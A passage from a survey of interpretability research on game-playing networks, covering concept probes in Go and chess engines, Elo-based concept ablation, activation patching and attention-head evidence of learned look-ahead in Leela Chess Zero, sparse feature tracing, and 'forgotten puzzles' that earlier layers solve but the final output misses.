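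The low score for *sente* therefore doesn't show that the networks represent it badly. The probe was predicting what a reviewer would write, so even a perfect score would not have made the probe a reliable guide to who has the initiative. The control word "opponents", for example, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Presumably neither network has a concept of the word, but reviewers seem to use it in recognisable kinds of position.

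The similarity between the two networks' scores matters more for anyone looking for superhuman knowledge. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the words, although one network played like an amateur and the other had learned by a method that produces far stronger programs. ELF OpenGo scored only very slightly higher on most words, so these probes barely measured whatever made it stronger.

How well a network encodes ladders may be linked to how well it plays them. Ladders were the hardest of the four board features to read, and they were harder to read from the imitation network than from ELF OpenGo. Tomlin and colleagues noticed that the imitation network often misplayed ladders, but they offer this only as an anecdote and make no causal claim about either network.

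### Two evaluations inside Stockfish

Stockfish 14.1 contains both the handmade evaluation and the small neural network that Stockfish now uses, which added 80 Elo points when it was introduced. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) could therefore run both on the same 100,000 positions. They report that a weighted sum of the 13 handmade scores, fitted to predict the network's evaluation, explained less than 50% of its variation.

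They then estimated how much each score contributed to r², averaged over all the combinations in which it could be added to the formula. Material contributed most to both evaluations. King safety contributed 0.086 to the handmade evaluation but only 0.019 to the network's. (The network's contributions add up to about 0.75. Contributions of this kind should add up to the total r², so this figure is hard to reconcile with the reported 50%.)

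Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. The probe score for "winnable", a concept that adjusts for endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed. Scores for king safety and threats were generally low.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found another, more effective way of evaluating king safety, although these numbers alone might suggest that it gives king safety little weight. They looked at positions in which the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The handmade formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. The network also did better with forks and with pawns close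 to promotion, even though it evaluated each position without looking ahead.

This is the reverse of the problem with irrelevant information. The network's evaluation seems to depend on something like king safety, but the probe scores poorly because its label comes from an inferior version of the concept. The evidence that the network uses the concept comes from inspecting positions by hand. It doesn't identify what the network computes, so nobody could use it to teach a player the network's better notion of king safety.

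### Training an engine without a concept

A year later, Pálsson and Björnsson measured the value of a concept by removing it from the training data, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. To test the bishop pair, for example, they discarded every position in which only one player had a pair of bishops. They trained a new network for Stockfish 15.1 on the remaining positions, then had it play 9,000 games against a network trained on the full set of positions.

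| Positions removed | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and removing it made no significant difference. The network trained without any positions in which only one side had both bishops gave the second bishop too little value, which suggests that the removal worked as intended.

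The researchers then trained probes on the normal network. The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost the same probe accuracy, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as many Elo points. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69, which could easily be due to chance with so few concepts.

Probe accuracy for the queen and the bishop pair was clearly lower on the retrained networks than on the normal network, but for the less important concepts it stayed about the same. A probe could detect a one-sided knight pair just as well in a network that had been trained without any examples of one. The knights are in the input, and enough of that information evidently reaches the activations for a probe to detect the pair, whether or not the network has learned what it is worth.

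The drop in accuracy between the normal and the retrained network was a better guide to importance. Its correlation with the Elo loss was 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks. Comparing the normal network with an untrained one, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero, didn't help, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.72. That comparison can show that training made a concept easier to read, which doesn't mean the concept matters for play.

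A network retrained without bishop-pair positions also misses whatever else it would have learned from them, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge. Their Elo figures measure how much stronger a network gets by learning a concept, not where a finished network uses it. Few people can afford to retrain a large engine from scratch for every concept they want to test.

The same study includes a case in which a linear probe misses information that is present. A network was trained to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then reconstruct it. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became more accurate at detecting whether White has a queen, then levelled off, then became less accurate. Meanwhile, the reconstructed position showed the queen at least as accurately as before. Since the reconstruction depends entirely on the 32 numbers, they must still have contained the information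 about the queen, and a neural network probe could still find it. A fall in a linear probe's accuracy may therefore mean only that the network has changed how it stores the information.

### Why human concepts fade in deeper layers

The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied belongs to a family of transformers that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained to reproduce Stockfish 16's judgements of positions from 10 million games. The largest has 270 million parameters and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people without search.

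Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network for six concepts: knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, and pawn advances on each wing. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, so some probes did little better than guessing, which gives 50%.

The paper's summary gives a 10–20% drop in accuracy on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions, but the full results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. With the best type of probe, accuracy for control of the centre fell only from 77.2% to 72.9%.

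Behavioural evidence also suggests that such a network does more than remember patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar transformer of the same size for *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They excluded from its training data every position with extra pieces from promotion, such as a third queen, or with two bishops of one colour on squares of the same shade. On puzzles with such positions, the transformer still found Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. From Chess960 starting positions, it made a legal move 96% of the time, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. But its move was among Stockfish's top three in only 52% of these positions, compared with 79% in ordinary test positions. The network seems to have learned rules and some tactics that transfer to unfamiliar boards,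 but its strategy transfers less well.

The fall in deeper layers also happens in ordinary chess, so it is a separate result. If Lomasov and colleagues are right that it is a drift towards alien concepts, these layers would be a good place to look for superhuman knowledge. Another possibility, which McGrath and colleagues had raised for threats and imbalance in AlphaZero, is that deeper layers drop information that is no longer needed to choose a move. For example, information about a knight outpost may help the network evaluate a knight move, but later layers can then use the result of that evaluation and overwrite the information about the outpost.

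The Hex study somewhat supports this second reading. Patterns that could win at once were easiest to read in the final layers, while patterns useful only later in the game were easiest to read in the middle ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may feed directly into the choice of move, or may need more layers to compute. They see a similar trend in McGrath and colleagues' results for AlphaZero, where being in check was easiest to read in higher layers and material imbalance in lower ones. All six concepts in the transformer study are long-term, and some of its curves might have risen if it had included short-term concepts such as forks or mate threats.

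In Go, too, most terms were easiest to read in the middle to late layers, and scores tended to decline only towards the end. This is consistent with a network that builds up an assessment of the position and then turns it into a move, but not with a general rule that early layers use human concepts and later layers use alien ones.

The way Lomasov and colleagues took their measurements makes the fall harder to interpret. The network's input includes a candidate move, and they recorded the activations for the move it chose. Two of their three types of probe read only the vector from which the network estimates the probability of that move. If a position is labelled as an advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn, the chosen move may well be such an advance, so a probe at layer 2 could succeed by identifying the move. The researchers report no scores for the raw input or an untrained network that would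 rule this out. At layer 15, though, information about the rest of the board could be stored in the 78 vectors that these probes don't read.

The third type of probe does read all 79 vectors, and its accuracy also fell. But it first combines them with a single set of weights, and its overall accuracy in ordinary chess was 57–67%, depending on the concept, which is too low for the drop to establish that information has disappeared.

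At present, the second reading has more support. The first needs evidence of a non-human concept, and the disappearance of six human concepts isn't such evidence. Deeper layers could still contain non-human concepts, since a network can drop old information and compute something new in the same place. A learned evaluation can improve on a human formula, as Stockfish's network does in judging king safety, although that network is much shallower.

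### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Researchers should first check whether the transformer uses outposts. They could erase the outpost information at layer 5, in positions where the best move depends on it, and see whether the network chooses a different move. If it doesn't, the concept was probably never important to the choice, which would explain why it later disappears. They should also train more flexible probes on all 79 vectors at layer 15, using far more positions, in case the outpost information is still there in another form.

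The decisive test would use a variant of activation patching, which replaces part of the activation from one position with the corresponding part from another. Researchers would first find the directions in layer 15's activation space that predict the network's final estimate for each move. They would then keep the activation's components along those directions, replace the rest with components from unrelated positions, and run the last three layers.

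If the network still chose the same moves, layer 15 would contain little that mattered beyond the emerging answer, and the second reading would be right. If its play became much worse, something else in the layer would be affecting its choice. It might still be a human concept missing from the original list of six, so researchers would have to compare it with many more. For good evidence of the first reading, they would need to find a recurring feature that affects the move and that no combination of known concepts predicts.

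Such experiments depend on changing one thing at a time, which is difficult. Pálsson and Björnsson point to earlier work in which using a probe to remove a concept left some of it behind and sometimes damaged other useful features. A changed move after an edit could therefore come from general damage to the network. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that random edits of the same size change far fewer moves. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, examine the use of probes to edit representations in a transformer trained on sequences of chess moves.

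## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Probes for concepts such as king safety describe the current position, but chess players usually explain a move by what they plan to do next. An engine normally gets its plans from tree search. With the search switched off, the network still plays well after a single pass over the position. It may have learned a huge number of patterns, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed. It may also have learned *look-ahead*, representing future moves during the pass and using them to choose the current one.

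In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They studied only the engine's neural network. A slightly smaller version of that network, playing without search, reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2,600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

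There is some reason to expect this network to look ahead. Like AlphaZero's policy, it learned to reproduce the results of tree searches, in this case searches run by an earlier Leela model. But the training didn't specify how to reproduce them, and a large enough collection of patterns might be sufficient without look-ahead.

### One vector for each square

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each word or piece of a word. The network's 15 layers update these vectors step by step.

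Information moves between squares through *attention heads*, and each layer has 24 of them. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much the vector on one square receives from the vector on the other. Each head therefore computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the whole network computes about 1.5 million.

After the last layer, the network scores each move from only two vectors, those on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches (the *target square*). Whatever the network has computed about a knight move to g6 must therefore end up on one of those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved in them. This gave them specific places to look, which the AlphaZero studies had lacked. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a design of this kind that added over 100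 Elo points to Leela's strength, and lists the link between activations and squares among the design's advantages.

The original network takes in the current position and earlier ones from the game, eight in all. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work from the current position alone, so they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

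### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, since people don't either. They wanted positions where simple pattern matching would probably fail, so they started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning move and includes the best continuation for both sides. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the solver's winning move is the first, the opponent's reply is the second, and the solver's next move is the third.

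The researchers used a much smaller network, with only 390,000 parameters, to represent a player who relies on simple patterns. They discarded every puzzle in which this weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if Leela fails a puzzle, nobody knows which of many wrong lines to look for inside it. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

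In one of them, White wins by moving a knight to g6 with check. Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. This takes the pawn off the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The target squares of the three moves are g6, g6 and h4. A player who only counted material would reject the first move because it gives away a knight.

The selection favoured sacrifices like this one. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. Nearly all of Jenner and colleagues' results are stronger for these puzzles than for the rest.

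### Swapping activations between two positions

Activation patching compares two positions, the original puzzle and an altered version in which the winning move no longer works. The researchers run the network on both and save the activations. Then they run it on the original again, replacing one square's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered position. If the winning move's probability falls sharply, the replaced vector must have contained something the network needed.

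The choice of altered position is critical. If the two positions differ in many ways, nearly every vector will differ too, and the experiment will reveal little about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that

- cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10%,
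- hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it, and
- did not make the position much better for the solver, since that usually meant that some other move had become very strong.

From these they chose the change that affected the weak network's policy least. The chosen change matters to Leela's play but has little effect on a simple pattern-matcher. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, where a piece would block the rook's check along the h-file. The sacrifice would then lose a knight for nothing, although the knight move looks much the same.

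Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Replacing the vector on the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. In each puzzle, 61 squares remained after also excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Replacing the vector on the most damaging of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

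The important square changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, the early layers depend most on h6, where the two positions differ. h4 becomes important in the middle layers, followed in the late layers by g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments with the network's estimate of its winning chances and got similar results, as expected, since the policy and the value share nearly all their computation.

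The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it lands on a different square from the first move. This is a little odd if the network calculates as a person would. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to need much representation. They also point out that a network that did not represent the opponent's best reply would have no reason to rate the first move lower.

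Patching shows that the network's output depends on the vector at h4, but not what that vector represents. It might encode a fact about the current board, such as that White's rook can reach the h-file. A learned pattern for sacrifices could use that fact without representing any sequence of moves. The other experiments partly answer this objection.

### Heads that connect later moves to the first

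If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's.

They then tested this connection by *ablation*, setting that single weight to zero. In just over 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to take it from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. That is a large effect for one weight out of 1.5 million, but it was smaller in almost nine puzzles out of ten, and in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights had the larger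 effect. L12H12 therefore seems to be specialised for certain sacrifices, and the network must have other ways to solve many of the puzzles.

A second group of heads seems to compute the consequences of a future move. The weights of some heads closely match how a piece moves, so a "knight head" connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues inspected the heads and found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook will land on h4, the rook heads could carry information about it from h4 to the squares it would attack.

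To test this, the researchers blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes the move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square open, so that the network could still represent the move and would lose only its consequences. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there was still something to work out. In 60% of these, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or the right heads at a random square, had little effect, which is evidence against general damage as the explanation. The result is also harder to explain by a fixed fact about h4, because the network needs information about what a particular piece would do from a square it has not reached yet.

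### Reading the third move with a probe

The last experiment asks whether the activations specify the third move. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the way L12H12 compares two squares. Let t₁ be the first move's target square, which the policy already reveals, and h_y the vector on square y at some layer. The probability that the third move lands on y is

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

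Here U and V are matrices that the probe learns, each reducing a vector from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a constant. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it predicted the correct target square in 92% of cases. The same probe on a network with random parameters was correct in 15% of cases, so the probe can't be solving the puzzles by itself.

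However, a random network is a fairly easy baseline to beat. In forced lines with one good continuation, a probe might find the third move from a clear description of the board and the first move, even if the network had never computed it. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a stricter comparison in a very different system, an image generator trained to draw its next move on a picture of the board. Probes on the generator's activations predicted both the opponent's reply and the solver's next move better than probes given the board and the true first move. The researchers excluded squares used by earlier moves, because a probe could otherwise have succeeded just by finding the mark the generator was drawing. Both future moves were easiest to read halfway through the network.

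Future moves can apparently be read from a system that only had to produce the current one. For Leela, the ablations also give evidence that the network uses these future moves.

### Longer lines

Jenner and colleagues list several limits of their study. They chose unusually tactical positions, and chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. They followed only the best line, so they could not tell whether the network does *search*, which would mean comparing that line with others. They identified some working parts of the network but no complete algorithm.

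Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the same network on longer lines. He used the earlier puzzles for lines of up to five moves and collected about 2,200 more puzzles with seven-move lines. These counts include both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

Cruz found information about the fifth and seventh moves, although it weakens with distance. Probes could locate the seventh move's target square slightly more often than probes on a random network. Patching that square had a small effect on the first move in most of the groups he tested. He concludes that seven moves is close to the network's limit.

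His more useful finding is that the results depend heavily on the geometry of the line. He labels each puzzle by its target squares, giving a new digit to each new square. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. L12H12 matters much more for 112 puzzles than for other types. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head stands out. L12H12 is also more active when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, plays a similar role in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

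The same pattern of squares has similar effects earlier and later in a line. When a capture on one square precedes a move to a new square, the new square tends to matter a lot, whether the pattern covers moves one to three or moves three to five. L12H12 can carry information to the first move's square from the fifth move's square as well as the third's. Cruz infers that the network has learned a general mechanism it can apply at several points in a line. He reports exceptions to the rule, and the evidence for it at the seventh move is weaker.

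He also found that probes can read the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves has no clear direct effect. The network evidently encodes these moves, but how it uses them is still unknown.

### Several lines at once

To find out whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. One of the moves had to be correct, and both needed a clear continuation. The two lines also had to use different squares so that he could separate their effects. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all these conditions.

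For the two lines, A and B, replacing the vector on the target square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Replacing the vector on the target square of B's third move often had the same effect. So information about a later move in a line the network might not choose contributes to its decision.

This is evidence that the network represents more than one line, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. A network that scored each line separately, and compared them only at the end when converting scores to probabilities, would produce the same result. L12H12 is consistent with this, since it mostly carried information within each line and not between them. The samples are also small, from 36 to 111 puzzles for the four patterns Cruz plots.

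Tree search does much more than this, because it uses its results so far to choose which continuation to examine next. Nobody has shown that Leela's network does anything similar. If it does, it must do so within 15 layers, however hard the position is.

Cruz says that he cannot tell real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The disagreement is partly about words. Suppose the network has learned the rule "sacrifice the knight if the rook can then give mate on the open file". That is a pattern, but applying it involves representing a future rook move and using it to choose a knight move, so it also counts as look-ahead. A more useful question is how general the mechanism is. The piece-movement heads suggest that it is fairly general, as do the similar effects of similar geometry at different distances, but the strong dependence on puzzle type suggests a collection of narrower mechanisms.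 Repeating the patching experiments on positions unlike any in the training data would help decide between these possibilities.

### Tracing a decision through sparse features

L12H12 and the piece-movement heads explain part of the network's computation, but most of it lies outside them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to follow a decision through the whole of BT4, a later and larger Leela network with 1,024 numbers per square. BT4 also learned by imitating the visit counts of tree searches (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026). Without search, it solved 97.0% of Lin and colleagues' mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% of their mate-in-fives. A mate in five is nine moves long by Cruz's count, but a network may be able to start such a line correctly without representing its end.

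Individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated computations. *Sparse decomposition* describes the same computation with a much longer list of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. In each layer of BT4, attention moves information between squares, and then a small neural network called an MLP processes each square's vector separately. Lin and colleagues trained a substitute for each of these components.

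The substitute for the MLP, a *transcoder*, turns the input vector x into a list of feature strengths z, and z into an approximation ŷ of the MLP's output:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D are learned. Top-K keeps the 30 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so at most 30 of the 16,384 features are active on any square. *Lorsa*, the substitute for attention, also has 16,384 features per layer. Each of its features passes a single number between squares, so a researcher can see which square the information came from.

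Lin and colleagues interpret a feature by looking at the squares where it is most active, then write a rule for it and test the rule on other positions. One feature is active exactly where the opponent has a knight. Other features match their rules less closely. For a feature that they interpret as a threat of mate by the opponent's queen, the rule held 67% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fit the rule. They suspect that the network divides such concepts more finely than their rules do. Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons.

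To explain a move, the researchers remove one active feature at a time and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, then test whether removing an earlier feature changes the strength of a later one. If it does, they connect the two in a diagram they call a *reasoning pathway*.

One of their examples appears to be Jenner and colleagues' knight puzzle. BT4 plays the knight to g6, and the pathway for this move contains features for the h7 pawn's control of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. Other features, including one in layer 14, carry the information from h4 to g6. This account of the combination is much the same as Jenner and colleagues', although it comes from a larger Leela network and a different method.

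Their most detailed case is a position where White can give mate at once. The queen captures the pawn on h7, with support from a bishop on d3, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because its own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 nevertheless gives the mating move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues changed various features and recorded the new probability:

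| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Add a feature for the rook's defence to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |
| Subtract a queen-exchange feature at double strength | 32.4% |

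The rook experiment is a convincing test of what the feature means. If the feature means that the rook defends a square, adding it to h7 should make the queen capture look bad, and it does. The bishop experiment is less clear. Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect of the first change to similar features in other layers, which can make up for the loss. Subtracting features at double strength has a much larger effect, but it also produces activations that the network would probably never compute on its own, so general damage could explain some of the collapse.

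The g2 pawn has no part in the mate, yet BT4 strongly prefers the mating move once the pawn is gone. Lin and colleagues argue that the network gives too much weight to defence. They think the pawn makes White's queen seem protected, which leads the network to favour a quieter move. The figures support only part of this explanation. Removing the pawn feature adds about 62 percentage points to the mating move, whereas weakening the queen-exchange feature, a main link in the explanation, adds fewer than four. The method has found an input that causes the mistake, but how that input changes the output is still mostly unexplained.

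Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's two most likely moves in many positions. On average, only 7% of the important features appeared in both. Removing a feature affected later features in its own pathway much more than those in the other pathway. This agrees with Cruz's experiments, which suggested that the network works on its candidate moves largely in parallel. The design of the policy encourages this, since each move's score comes from the squares where that move starts and ends. The overlap was lowest, at 1.6%, when the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions the second move has a probability of 10% at most, and Lin and colleagues warn that pathways for unlikely moves are noisy.

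The substitutes reproduce more than 60% of the variation in every component's output, but the rest may include important computation that no feature describes. The researchers chose the handful of cases they examined in detail, and people had to interpret the features because language models could not yet do so reliably.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies individual heads in Maia, an eight-layer chess network that also plays without search. It reports that the same network relies on deeper attention layers when it plays at a higher skill level. The test positions include knight forks, which Jenner and colleagues cite as something a network could recognise by shape alone, so using deeper layers does not necessarily mean looking further ahead.

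### Plans among an engine's reasons

A probe for king safety probably wouldn't explain why Leela plays the knight to g6. It might indicate that Black's king is in danger, but it would probably give a similar result for the altered position, where a piece on h6 makes the same move a mistake. The move works in the original position because Black must capture the knight, which opens the file and lets the rook give mate. One could write a function that labels positions where this plan works, but only after discovering the plan. Schut and colleagues later avoided some of this difficulty by extracting from AlphaZero concepts defined over sequences of moves.

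Jenner and colleagues' probe can be seen as a small reporter for plans. It outputs the square where the solver's next move will land. An engine can check whether that move is good, but not whether the probe reports *Leela's* plan. All the probe's training labels came from the best line, and the researchers kept only puzzles where Leela also preferred that line. A probe that reports Leela's plan would therefore score the same on this data as one that reports the objectively best continuation. This is a version of the ambiguity between Christiano and colleagues' two reporters.

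Researchers could separate the two using puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They could play out Leela's preferred moves for both sides, one position at a time, to get the line it would follow, then check whether the probe's output agrees with that line or with the correct solution. Cruz observed that in some puzzles where Leela preferred a different first move, L12H12 still mainly connected the squares of the correct line. The network may therefore contain part of a solution that its output does not show, which would be latent knowledge in the strict sense. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solution the network finds and then drops.

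None of this has taught a strong player anything new about chess. The puzzles came with solutions, and without search the network that Jenner and colleagues studied is weaker than the best humans. The closest thing to a lesson is a middlegame position from Lin and colleagues, where the only move that keeps White's advantage is a knight sacrifice on e5. They say that even their best annotator, rated above 2,100, might miss it and make a natural developing move with the bishop. BT4 ranks the sacrifice first, at 42.7%. The pathway links it to an open file for a rook, a later queen check on f7 and a likely reply by Black's queen. A player could study these reasons and check them on the board, but Lin and colleagues don't report whether doing so helped anyone find similar sacrifices.

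## Correct moves a network discards and errors it does not notice

Cruz noticed that Leela's network sometimes connects the squares of the correct line even when it ranks a different first move highest. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reported a related pattern in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In some puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the right move first, but the final output ranks another move above it. They later expanded the paper into *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which calls these cases *forgotten puzzles*. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, also without tree search.

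### Reading a move from an earlier layer

The part of the network that scores moves normally receives only the last layer's vectors. The *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models, gives it an earlier layer's vectors instead. This can work because each layer adds its results to the vectors it receives, so vectors from different layers have roughly the same format.

Leela's network complicates this by rescaling the vectors after every addition. Each layer performs two updates:

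h′ = LN(αh + A(h))

h″ = LN(αh′ + M(h′))

Here h stands for the vectors on the squares, A for the output of the attention heads, and M for the output of the MLP; α is a constant of about 2.34. LN (*layer normalisation*) gives the numbers in each vector a standard average and spread, then multiplies them by learned scales and adds learned constants.

To read layer 9, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set A and M to zero in every later layer. They keep the rescaling so that the vectors have the form the scoring stage requires, but they drop the constants. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method needs no training, which is an advantage because a decoder trained to reproduce the final output from earlier layers would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

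The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last. In games between the layers' policies, the ratings rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,117 at layer 11, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. Later layers therefore generally play much better, but Leela's ranking of moves has little to do with its final ranking until about layer 12. In the language model GPT-2, by contrast, the ranking of possible next words approaches the final ranking steadily from layer to layer.

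A reading from layer 9 gives the move the network would output if its last five layers did nothing. The network never runs that way, so the reading is evidence about what the layer contains rather than about a decision the network made and then reversed.

### How common forgotten puzzles are

The complete network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A later experiment implies that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles it fails, or about two in five, are forgotten puzzles. Several other Leela networks of different sizes show the same pattern.

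For closer study, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50%, so it could follow the winning line after the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A similar search found 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network selects a quiet move in 68.3% of them.

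### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black's queen is on h3, deep in White's position. Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with check. After any other move, Stockfish puts Black more than four pawns behind. The network's probabilities for five queen moves change as follows:

| Layer | Capture on f1 | Capture on h2 | Capture on g3 | Retreat to c8 | Retreat to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
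| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 15.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 12.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning move already ranks first at layer 0, but that layer gives 98% of its probability to the queen's four possible captures, so it may be scoring captures highly without distinguishing much between them. At layer 12, the other captures nearly disappear and only the winning one remains. Layer 12 also contains L12H12, the head that links the third move's square to the first's. Cutting that connection in this puzzle lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

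The last two layers then move most of the probability to quiet moves, especially queen retreats. Leela's value output, which gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, does not support that choice. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1, but a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat to c8, which the policy ranks first.

### Testing whether the network had really found the solution

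Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, 5,597 of which were usable for activation patching. In 85.9% of these, replacing the vector on the third move's target square reduced the network's preference for the correct move by a larger amount than 95% of replacements on random squares did. Probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

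So the network represents the later move, and this information raises the final probability of the correct first move. But an earlier layer may have ranked that first move highest without using look-ahead. The researchers tested this by cutting L12H12's connection and reading layer 13. They used the 2,068 puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and where layer 13 ranked the correct move first. The cut removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead.

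They also cut a similar connection in layer 13 for all 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which that layer ranks the correct move first. This displaced the move in 32.2% of cases (about 1,200 puzzles, or a seventh of the whole collection), compared with 8.4% for control cuts. The true number may be higher, since look-ahead information can take other routes through the network.

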